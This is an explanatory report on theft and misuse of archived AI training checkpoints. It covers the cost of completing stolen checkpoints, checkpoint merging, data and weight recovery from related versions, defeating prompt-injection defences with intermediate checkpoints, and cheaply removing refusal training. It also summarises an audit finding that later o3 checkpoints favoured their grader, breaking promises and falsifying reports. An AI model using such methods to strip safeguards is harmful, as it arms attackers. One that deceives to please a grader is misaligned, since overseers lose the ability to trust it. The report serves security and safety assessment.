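# Theft and misuse risks of archived AI training checkpoints

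## What a training archive contains and why developers keep it

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months until the model can predict text, follow instructions and solve problems. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it by training it further. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals. Each copy is called a checkpoint (some companies say "snapshot"), and the checkpoints a developer keeps make up its training archive.

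The archive is a security problem because many of its checkpoints were saved before refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Released models usually decline to help with tasks like building a weapon because they have had this training. An archive can hold hundreds of checkpoints, including some that are nearly as capable as the released model but have not been trained to refuse.

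### What each stage of training leaves behind

Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model processes trillions of words of text. After each batch, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word slightly better. Developers often save a checkpoint every few hours, so this stage produces most of the files. These checkpoints are all versions of a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

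Towards the end of pretraining, the developer lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, until it is close to zero, and often switches to a smaller, higher-quality set of text. Test scores tend to rise quickly during this phase, so a checkpoint from just before it can be noticeably weaker than one from just after, even though the phase uses little computing. The last checkpoint of the phase is the finished base model, which the later training stages build on.

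The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Checkpoints from this stage behave like assistants, and whether they refuse anything depends on whether the examples included refusals. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Current models get much of their skill in coding and mathematics from this stage. Its later checkpoints are usually near-final, meaning their capabilities are close to the finished model's. Refusal training comes last in this simplified order and produces a safety-trained model, the kind companies normally release.

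Real training runs are less tidy, because developers mix refusal examples into earlier stages or go back and forth between stages, and they publish little about the order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 divides training only into pretraining and then "post-training and fine-tuning". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the training summary for the next model. Outsiders therefore can't tell from public documents which files in the company's archive lack refusal training. Only the developer can record this for each checkpoint, and without such a record, even its own staff would find the archive hard to judge.

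Developers usually create helpful-only models, which follow all instructions, including harmful ones, as a deliberate side branch of this sequence. They take a checkpoint from the main line and train it to comply, or they repeat the later stages without the safety material. They use these models for testing, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses to discuss the subject. One release can involve several of these branches. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple helpful-only snapshots, multiple snapshots with broad safety training, and the final release candidate.

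Base models and helpful-only models are unsafeguarded, and so is any model run without its external filters. These filters are programs that screen requests and answers, and they are separate from the weights. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. They have different names because Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. A thief who copied the weights of Fable, the public model, would therefore also have Mythos, without the filters of either.

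### How large the files are

A model with one trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, has a checkpoint of 2 terabytes (TB). That order of magnitude is realistic. In its study of how to protect the weights of the most advanced models, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put their size in the terabytes and expected substantial growth.

A developer that wants to resume training exactly where it stopped needs more than the weights. Adam, the standard family of optimizers, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent adjustment signals and one of their squares. In a common format, each weight then takes up 2 bytes for the 16-bit value, 4 bytes for a high-precision copy of it, and 4 bytes for each of the two averages:

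2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight

The full training state of the same model is therefore about 14 TB. Developers can shrink the file by storing the averages in fewer bits. The remaining items, such as the position in the training data, add almost nothing. An archive of 200 checkpoints takes 400 TB if it holds only weights and 2,800 TB if it holds full training states.

A thief needs only the smaller file, which holds the weights. The optimizer's averages help the original run resume smoothly, but the model can be run or fine-tuned without them. Someone who breaks into the 2.8-petabyte archive can get a working model by copying 2 TB, or one part in 1,400. The archive's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to rob, and may even help the thief a little. RAND counts the large size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and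 block. But a computing cluster that writes a 14 TB training state every few hours routinely moves seven times as much data as the thief would, so a defender who watches only for unusual volume inside the building would have trouble picking out the theft.

### Why developers keep checkpoints

Developers originally kept checkpoints to recover from failures. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and some of them will break. Without a saved checkpoint, the developer would have to start over. Training can also become numerically unstable, with the model's error jumping suddenly and not coming back down. Engineers then return to a checkpoint from before the jump and try again, perhaps skipping the data that triggered it. Recovery requires full training states, but only recent ones, and it gives developers very little reason to keep them once the run has ended successfully.

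Tests for dangerous capabilities call for a wider selection of snapshots. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on tests of hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, the company counted every score that any snapshot had achieved. If it had tested only the final model, it could have understated what the training was able to produce.

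Refusals also distort the tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran expert red teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help) and uplift trials (experiments measuring how much a model improves people's performance at a task). Refusals tended to lower the results on these and on some automated biology tests, so several of the published scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. A developer that deletes such a snapshot after release cannot rerun the tests on it when someone disputes a score or finds a better way to draw out the model's capabilities.

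Some developers have also promised to preserve released models after retiring them. The research reason for keeping intermediate checkpoints is auditing, which means finding out how a model came to behave as it does. A researcher has to compare earlier versions to learn when a habit appeared and which stage of training produced it, because the finished model shows only the end result.

### An audit that depended on old checkpoints

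The fullest published example concerns OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader instead of doing what its users or developers want. This is hard to test because both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

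Their way round this was to change what the model takes to be true about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party, for instance OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same task and compared them. For some behaviour *f*, the measure is

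gap = rate of *f* (grader wants *f*, other party does not) − rate of *f* (other party wants *f*, grader does not)

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties, and large and positive for one that sides with the grader. Naming two opposed parties matters because, in early trials that named one party at a time, a model would learn that the grader liked some coding style, infer that users must like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

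Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, from early to late in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They began with trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where no answer is correct. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

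In the next test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its assignment only by using it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences.

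On two of the four main coding evaluations, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed, and the researchers do not know why. Both sets of documents also lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below where it started, probably because they mentioned honesty so often, so the gaps are more reliable than the individual percentages. The researchers looked for more ordinary explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for the change. They also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except with the model trained to please users. The result is reasonably solid for this one run, but it is not known whether other developers' runs would show the same thing.

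No one could have done this with the released o3, because the finding compares points in a training run and required versions from before safety training, which might have masked the change. The researchers also needed the weights themselves because they had to retrain each checkpoint; stored transcripts of old answers would not have been enough. The finding came more than a year after o3's release, and the earliest and latest of the four checkpoints had already been used in a 2025 study of training against scheming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, concludes that developers should audit checkpoints during training as well as models after deployment.

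One drawback for whoever runs the archive is that an audit of a few checkpoints can create many new models, none of which has had safety training either. Six pairings of parties, three style features and two directions make 36 retrained models per checkpoint, or 144 for the four, not counting the honesty tests. The researchers retrained all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, so each of the 144 was a complete model rather than a small add-on file. Saving them all would take 288 TB at the trillion-weight size used above.

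### Theft and misuse

A stored checkpoint is stolen when someone copies its weights to a machine the developer does not control. It can also be misused without being moved, if someone runs the model where it is for a purpose the developer would not allow. That person might be an employee with a legitimate account on a testing server, or an intruder who has taken over the account.

Theft is worse than misuse because the developer cannot undo it. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights still needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they might be able to infer from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. Once the model is running, the thief can use it unmonitored for as long as they like, whereas in a case of misuse the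 developer can still log what happens and cut the person off.

Misuse is much easier to attempt than theft, since many people have good reason to run these models. For example, Anthropic engages outside evaluators who may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A defence against theft may not prevent misuse. Software that lets a tester question a helpful-only model without access to its file keeps the tester from taking the weights, but still gives them the model's answers.

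RAND's security levels are a common measure of protection against theft. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind them, and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each class as the protection needed to stop it.

| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers trying many targets at random |
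| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no specific target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
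| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in a handful of operations |

Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the ones before it, and each security level includes the protective measures of the lower ones. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, so an archive at SL2 may be well defended against strangers and still offer no assurance against its own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and it defines that level modestly, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Its study covered the theft, copying or imitation of weights but not the abuse of legitimate access to a running model. If a developer reports SL3 for its archive, a reviewer still has to ask who can run the helpful-only models and who reads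 the logs.

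## Judging what a thief could do with each checkpoint

A checkpoint's rating depends mostly on what a thief could do with it on the day of the theft and how much it would cost to bring it up to the level of the finished model. Whoever runs the archive needs to know both, because a checkpoint from shortly before the end of pretraining can score poorly on tests yet need only a few million dollars of further training to become a much stronger base model.

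### The cost of finishing a stolen checkpoint

A thief who wants the model the developer ended up with has to pay for the rest of pretraining and then for the stages after it:

remaining cost = (1 − *f*)*C* + *P*

Here *C* is the compute needed for the whole pretraining run, *f* is the fraction of it that the developer had used when saving the checkpoint, and *P* is the compute needed for post-training, which covers instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and anything else that follows pretraining. Engineers usually measure *C* in operations, which are individual additions and multiplications.

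The largest training run of known size produced the model Grok 4 and took about 5×10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. The example below imagines a pretraining run of that size. To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide them by the number that a chip completes in an hour and multiply by the hourly rental price:

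cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. For Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The central estimates in the table use 25% and $2, and the ranges use the extremes.

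| Fraction done (*f*) | Operations left, (1 − *f*)*C* | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5×10²⁶ | $560 million | $300 million to $1.4 billion |
| 0.9 | 5×10²⁵ | $110 million | $60 million to $280 million |
| 0.99 | 5×10²⁴ | $11 million | $6 million to $28 million |

Under the same assumptions, the whole run costs about $1.1 billion. Few organisations could afford to finish it from the halfway point, but many could afford $11 million.

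The post-training cost *P* is much harder to estimate because it varies so widely between developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. At $2 an hour, that is $10,000. This figure leaves out the cost of building DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose skills DeepSeek passed on to V3 at this stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Olmo 3* that post-training took about 9 of 56 days for the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Composer 2.5, a coding model that the software company Cursor built on another company's weights, is at the other extreme. According to *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article, 85% of its total computing went into Cursor's own post-training, which would make that stage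 nearly six times as large as everything before it.

Since *P* is the same whichever pretraining checkpoint the thief starts from, a large *P* shrinks the relative differences in remaining cost between checkpoints. Suppose post-training takes 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of *C*. Chips run at lower utilisation in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at its tasks. At 10% utilisation and $2 an hour, post-training would cost another $560 million. The total remaining cost would then be about $670 million from the 90% checkpoint and $570 million from the 99% checkpoint, a small difference to anyone who can pay either amount. The remaining cost would fall steeply later, during post-training.

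The formula applies only if the thief has suitable data and knows how to continue the run. Learning how to continue it can cost more than the run itself. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went on work including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A thief benefits from the experiments behind the completed part of the run, but may have to repeat those behind the remainder unless the developer's training code and notes were on the same server as the checkpoint.

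The formula can also overstate what a thief needs to spend, since many harmful uses don't require a model as good as the finished one. A short round of instruction tuning turns a base model into a usable assistant at a tiny fraction of the cost of full post-training. It is therefore best to treat the remaining cost as the cost of catching up with the developer, and to judge the danger on the day of the theft by the checkpoint's current capability.

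### How capability grows during a run

The best evidence on intermediate checkpoints comes from open projects that publish them, especially the Allen Institute's OLMo series. *How2Everything* (2026) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 on How2Bench, a benchmark of how well a model writes step-by-step instructions. These are the scores for the version with 7 billion weights:

| Checkpoint | Share of pretraining steps done | Score |
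|---|---|---|
| Step 9,000 | 1% | 0.09 |
| Step 46,000 | 5% | 2.61 |
| Step 93,000 | 10% | 4.74 |
| Step 187,000 | 20% | 7.10 |
| Step 371,000 | 40% | 7.66 |
| Step 557,000 | 60% | 8.39 |
| Step 743,000 | 80% | 8.84 |
| Step 928,646 | 100% | 10.43 |
| After midtraining | – | 22.29 |
| After post-training | – | 27.36 |

The score rises quickly over the first fifth of pretraining, then slowly for most of the run. It more than doubles in midtraining, the short phase of better text and a falling learning rate that completes the base model. An archive operator who judged danger by the fraction of training done would overestimate the differences between checkpoints from the middle of the run (those at 40% and 80% score almost the same) and badly underestimate the increase from the end of pretraining to the end of midtraining.

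A checkpoint's capability also depends on the model's size. The 1-billion-weight version finished pretraining at 1.59, rose to 6.39 in midtraining and fell to 5.96 in post-training. The 32-billion-weight version was at 12.29 by step 72,000, early in its run, which was already higher than the 7-billion-weight version's last pretraining checkpoint. The fraction of training completed is therefore not useful for comparing checkpoints from different runs, because an early checkpoint of a new flagship model may be more capable than the finished version of a small one.

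Olmo 3 improved even more sharply late in training. By the end of pretraining, its 7-billion-weight version had been trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 97.5% of its base-training tokens, and averaged 23.5 on a set of mathematics tests. Midtraining on another 100 billion tokens raised the average to 59.8. A final stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, then lowered it by about five points. For the 32-billion-weight version, midtraining took about a day and a half on 1,024 chips, including tests and merging. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use, this comes to roughly $74,000, in a project they estimate cost $2.75 million.

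There are two reasons for the jump. One is that lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle into a good setting, whereas at a high rate each update overshoots a little and they keep bouncing around it. The other is that the text is different. Olmo 3's midtraining mix is rich in mathematics and code problems, and it includes examples of instructions and written-out reasoning. The Allen Institute has published the mix, so a thief with an unfinished checkpoint would not have to assemble one. It is uncertain whether a public mix would do as much for a frontier model, whose pretraining text may already contain plenty of such material. EleutherAI's 2023 Pythia models, which have 154 saved checkpoints each, offer no evidence on this because their training included neither midtraining nor reinforcement learning.

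The gains are also uneven across skills. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project for recording research on model architecture, tested two baseline models before and after midtraining. Average scores rose in all four families of tests, but both models got worse at three individual tests, including HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and the trivia test Jeopardy. The largest changes were in handling long inputs. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, at 64,000 tokens one model rose from 17.5 to 57.0 and the other from 2.7 to 36.1. A thief who wanted a model to work through a large body of stolen code would find the checkpoints from before midtraining close to useless, but one who only wanted factual recall might hardly notice the difference.

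Low scores from a base model need careful interpretation, because a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may have learned the answer to a question and still fail the test. Part of the rise in scores during midtraining therefore probably comes from learning how to respond. It is fairer to give the checkpoint a few worked examples, or a brief round of instruction tuning, before scoring it. The developer can also record the checkpoint's loss, its average error in predicting text it has not seen. Loss takes little compute to measure and is a good guide to how capable the checkpoint could become with further training.

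### Averaging several late checkpoints

A thief with several checkpoints can sometimes get the benefit of the low-learning-rate phase without doing any training. The technique, called merging, takes the average of the checkpoints' weights, number by number:

merged model = (*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Averaging checkpoints produces a single model of the ordinary size and takes very little compute. It works when the checkpoints are scattered around the same good setting of the model's weights, because the scatter partly cancels out. *WSM* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which averaging checkpoints from one run approximates the effect of lowering the learning rate, and different ways of weighting the average correspond to different schedules for lowering it.

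The most thorough experiments are in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team. The team merged checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant. For a model with 100 billion weights, merging raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 54.3 to 61.6. For a model with 13 billion, the score rose from 31.1 to 36.6. The team then split a run of the smaller model in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch on 250 billion more, lowering the learning rate in one and holding it constant in the other. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch were clearly better than either branch early on, and about as good as the lowered-rate branch later.

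The number and spacing of archived checkpoints make some difference to the result of merging. By the end of training, merging 3 checkpoints gave an overall score nearly 1 point below merging 15, and the team settled on 10 for most of its work. The best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for the 13-billion-weight model and 80 billion for the 100-billion-weight model. Merging very early checkpoints could make the result worse, because the weights were still changing too fast.

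Other developers' results suggest that merging is mainly a substitute for the low-rate phase and adds little on top of it. Nvidia merged checkpoints throughout the 25-trillion-token run described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and the advantage over single checkpoints narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, though the base model Nvidia finally chose was still a merge. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers tried several merges after the learning rate had fallen. They found small gains in German and some losses elsewhere, and did not regard merging as a decisive source of capability. *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that a plain average gave lower and steadier loss than averages weighted towards recent checkpoints, so a thief would not need any special skill to merge them.

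A group of checkpoints from the late constant-rate phase should therefore be rated roughly equal to one checkpoint from after the learning rate has fallen. The group is still worth less than the finished base model, because averaging can't supply what the model would have learned from the better text in midtraining. At the trillion-weight size, the thief would have to move 20 TB for ten checkpoints instead of 2 TB for one. Three checkpoints would give most of the benefit and total 6 TB.

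### What reinforcement learning adds

Until about 2024, the finished base model contained most of what a thief could want, but reinforcement learning has changed this. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the improvement came from post-training. If so, a thief who stole only that base model would have lacked everything that set o3 apart from GPT-4o. The thief would still have had the starting point for OpenAI's flagship models over those 18 months, so a base checkpoint's age is a weak reason to treat it as harmless.

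Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight base model scores 43.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the version with full reasoning training scores 96.2. The comparison is rough because the two tests present the problems differently. The reasoning version's training includes an extra 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

How much reinforcement learning can add depends on the checkpoint it starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct. Over 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement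 learning, the loss at the end of pretraining was a good predictor of the final score. In the range they tested, the score followed

score = reference score + *B* × log₁₀(computing ÷ reference computing)

so each tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning added a fixed amount, *B*. Longer pretraining made *B* larger, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. A later checkpoint therefore starts higher and also gains more from each dollar the thief spends on it. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-weight language model that Shen and colleagues trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. These are tiny models, and nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier run, but Cursor saw the same link between loss and later reward in a 30-billion-weight coding model.

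Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If the ability is already there, a thief could get at it by asking a base model the same question many times. Shen and colleagues found some of each. On easy puzzles, training strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. The larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed. Cursor, by contrast, reported that both average results and the best of several attempts improved when it trained Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5. If a thief can check each answer automatically, for example by testing whether a program runs, a base checkpoint may be much more useful than its first-attempt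 score suggests. Repeated guessing is much less useful when checking an answer requires a slow and expensive experiment.

Composer 2 is also the best public example of an outsider finishing someone else's model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining it on mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The result scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two tests of practical software work, which put it close to the best systems of the time. Cursor did not need Moonshot's training data or optimizer state, but it did have modern chips and a large supply of realistic coding tasks. A criminal group would struggle to match either, though a rival company or a state might not.

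### What related checkpoints reveal about each other

A thief with a set of related checkpoints can average them, and can also extract information that would be harder to get from any single file. Researchers have shown that such sets can reveal the original weights behind a group of fine-tuned models, text in the training data, and weaknesses in a finished model's defences.

In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered original models from versions fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that adds a small, mathematically simple change to the original weights. Each version is the same original plus a different change, so the original can be worked out from enough of them. Five versions were enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion. On a standard measure of difference between images, where 0 means identical, the recovered model's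 pictures differed from the original's by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned versions. For Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, they used 12 versions after instruction tuning, or 8 after a further stage of training on human preferences. In both cases they recovered the original almost exactly, which undid the later training.

This attack would matter to a developer that stores its base model more securely than its fine-tuned variants, or that has deleted the base model and believes it is gone. It works only on LoRA variants. Horwitz and colleagues left full fine-tuning unsolved, and they knew of no major model whose developer had released several versions aligned through LoRA. The attack would not work on the retrained o3 checkpoints in the audit by Højmark and colleagues, because the researchers had retrained all the weights.

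Comparing two versions of a model can also reveal text that the developer added to or removed from the training data between them. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments and then retrained it with 25,000 tokens of newsgroup messages added. They searched for phrases to which the new version gave a much higher probability than the old one did. Given a single starting word, the search ranked second a phrase that occurred only six times in the messages. The same search on the new model alone did not put that phrase in the top 10,000. In other tests, they could recover text when the change amounted to as little as 0.0001% of the data.

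Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that deleting data does not necessarily help. They studied exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains a model without the unwanted text, so that the new version was never trained on it. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first half of each removed passage and counted how often the attack reproduced the second half word for word. The figures below are for a collection called MUSE.

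| Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

Most of the leak in the larger model comes from the old version alone, and the comparison adds about five percentage points. Having both versions also helped less as the old model memorised the text more thoroughly. On WMDP, a collection about hazardous knowledge, the rate for Llama 2 rose from 5.0% to 7.5%. The main problem for an archive is therefore that the old checkpoint still exists. A developer that removes private records or dangerous biology papers from its current model still has them in the archive, and keeping both versions makes the removed text somewhat easier to find.

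The third demonstration is more of a threat to the developer's customers. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested training that protects models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, had seemed strong. The standard automated attack often succeeded close to 0% of the time against SecAlign. Using checkpoints saved during the defence training, the researchers found inputs that defeated SecAlign in up to 96% of cases and StruQ in up to 100%. They used three models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, with 50 test cases for each combination. For one of the models, a single hidden text also worked in 75.3% of 198 new cases, compared with 0% for the standard attack.

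Yang and colleagues intended this as a test for developers to run before release, and they assumed that real attackers would not have the intermediate checkpoints. A thief who broke into the archive would have them. Deleting the intermediate checkpoints would not prevent the attack, because it still succeeded in 18 of 20 cases with only the undefended and defended weights. Weaknesses found in a Llama model carried over to a separately released Llama model 63.9% of the time, but none carried over from the other two model families. The attack would give the thief a way to target people who use the developer's own service, which running the stolen model would not. Nobody has shown that the same approach works as well against refusal training, but a thief with the weights would have other ways around that training.

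| Use of related checkpoints | What the attacker needs | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging into a better model | Weights of several checkpoints from one run | Over 100 billion weights |
| Recovering original weights | Weights of roughly 5 to 12 LoRA versions | 7 billion |
| Recovering added or removed text | Word probabilities from both versions, but not their weights | 7 billion |
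| Finding weaknesses in a defended model | Weights of the undefended and defended versions of it, or of a close relative | 8 billion |

Only averaging has been tested at close to frontier scale. A trillion-weight model is more than a hundred times larger than the other models in the table, and the results could change in either direction at that size. Unlike the other uses, recovering text doesn't require taking a file. An insider could do it with ordinary access to two running models, if the software shows the probability of each word. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that showing only part of the model's predictions made their attack less effective without making the model less useful.

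### A rating sheet

The sheet below rates five checkpoints from the imaginary developer above. Each model has a trillion weights, *C* is 5×10²⁶ operations, and post-training takes 10²⁶ operations. The dollar figures are the central estimates. In a real archive, the capability column would hold the loss and test scores, including scores from the developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Checkpoint | Capability now | Pretraining left | Post-training left | Total | What related files add | Value to a thief |
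|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through pretraining | Weak at most tasks; continues text | $560 million | $560 million | $1.1 billion | A modest gain from averaging | Low |
| 99% through pretraining, before the learning rate falls | Moderate; tests probably understate it | $11 million | $560 million | $570 million | Averaging may replace much of the low-rate phase | Medium |
| Finished base model | Broad knowledge; weaker at long tasks and reasoning | None | $560 million | $560 million | With the released model, may expose weaknesses in its defences | Medium |
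| 90% through post-training, no refusal training | Near-final | None | $56 million | $56 million | Same as for the base model | Very high |
| Helpful-only model made from the final version | Same as the finished model | None | None | None | Several LoRA variants may reveal the model they came from | Highest |

The second and third rows get the same rating because only about $11 million separates them, even though their test scores might differ widely. Both ratings depend heavily on *P*. If this developer spent as small a share on post-training as DeepSeek did on V3, the finished base model would be about $2 million away from the final one, and both rows would move up to "very high". The developer knows *P*, and an outside reviewer should ask for it before accepting any claim that base models are of little use to a thief.

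The released model has the same capability as the helpful-only model in the last row, and the only work left for a thief is to remove its refusals. The next section estimates how much work that takes. The ratings also need revising when the archive changes. For example, a new batch of LoRA variants can make files already in the archive more valuable, and a reviewer who checks each file only on the day it arrives would miss this.

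## How much danger missing refusal training adds

A thief who copies a helpful-only model can ask it for help with an attack the same day, whereas the released model would refuse most such requests. This is the usual reason for guarding helpful-only models most closely.

The main objection is that anyone holding safety-trained weights can remove the refusals cheaply, by training the model a little further or by editing the weights directly. If removal costs a few hundred dollars and leaves the model's abilities intact, the two thefts are about equally bad. A developer that locks up its helpful-only models but keeps its safety-trained ones on a weaker server has then achieved very little. The quantity to estimate is

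extra danger = danger from a stolen helpful-only model − danger from a stolen safety-trained model after the thief has removed its refusals

Missing refusal training adds little to the danger from most outside thieves. It adds more when people can use a model but can't alter it, and when developers protect their models by limiting what the models know.

### What removal costs

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports the best-known price for removing refusal training. The researchers spent less than $200, including the rent of a single chip, to fine-tune the largest chat model that Meta had released at the time, and one engineer did most of the work. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 78.9% and the fine-tuned one refused 0.4% (three requests). The fine-tuned model scored 0.01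 higher than the original on each of two standard multiple-choice tests, MMLU (academic knowledge) and HellaSwag.

That was one family of models, small by current standards. The research organisation FAR.AI later looked at how the effect changes with size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each model they multiplied two measurements:

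effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

The "safety gap" is a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate after refusal training is removed, minus the same product before removal. In the biology tests on Llama 3, the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removal hardly changed it. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would therefore score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81, while most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Qwen 2.5 followed the same pattern.

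The gap widens with size because larger models know more while their refusals hold up about equally well. Someone who tests only the finished model, with its refusals in place, will therefore underestimate the largest models the most. The exact values are less reliable because the knowledge test consists of harmless questions with four possible answers. A model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and a model that picks the right answer may still write poor instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and that they did not test models whose developers had tried to make the safeguards hard to remove.

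The newest results come from Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), who edited the weights of 24 open-weight models in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. The largest, Moonshot's Kimi K2, has a trillion weights, like the example used earlier. The researchers work for Cracken AI, a security company that needs a model for authorised hacking tests, so they tried to remove only refusals about cybersecurity. The comparison across all 24 models took about 600 chip-hours, which at $3 an hour is $1,800, or an average of $75 per model.

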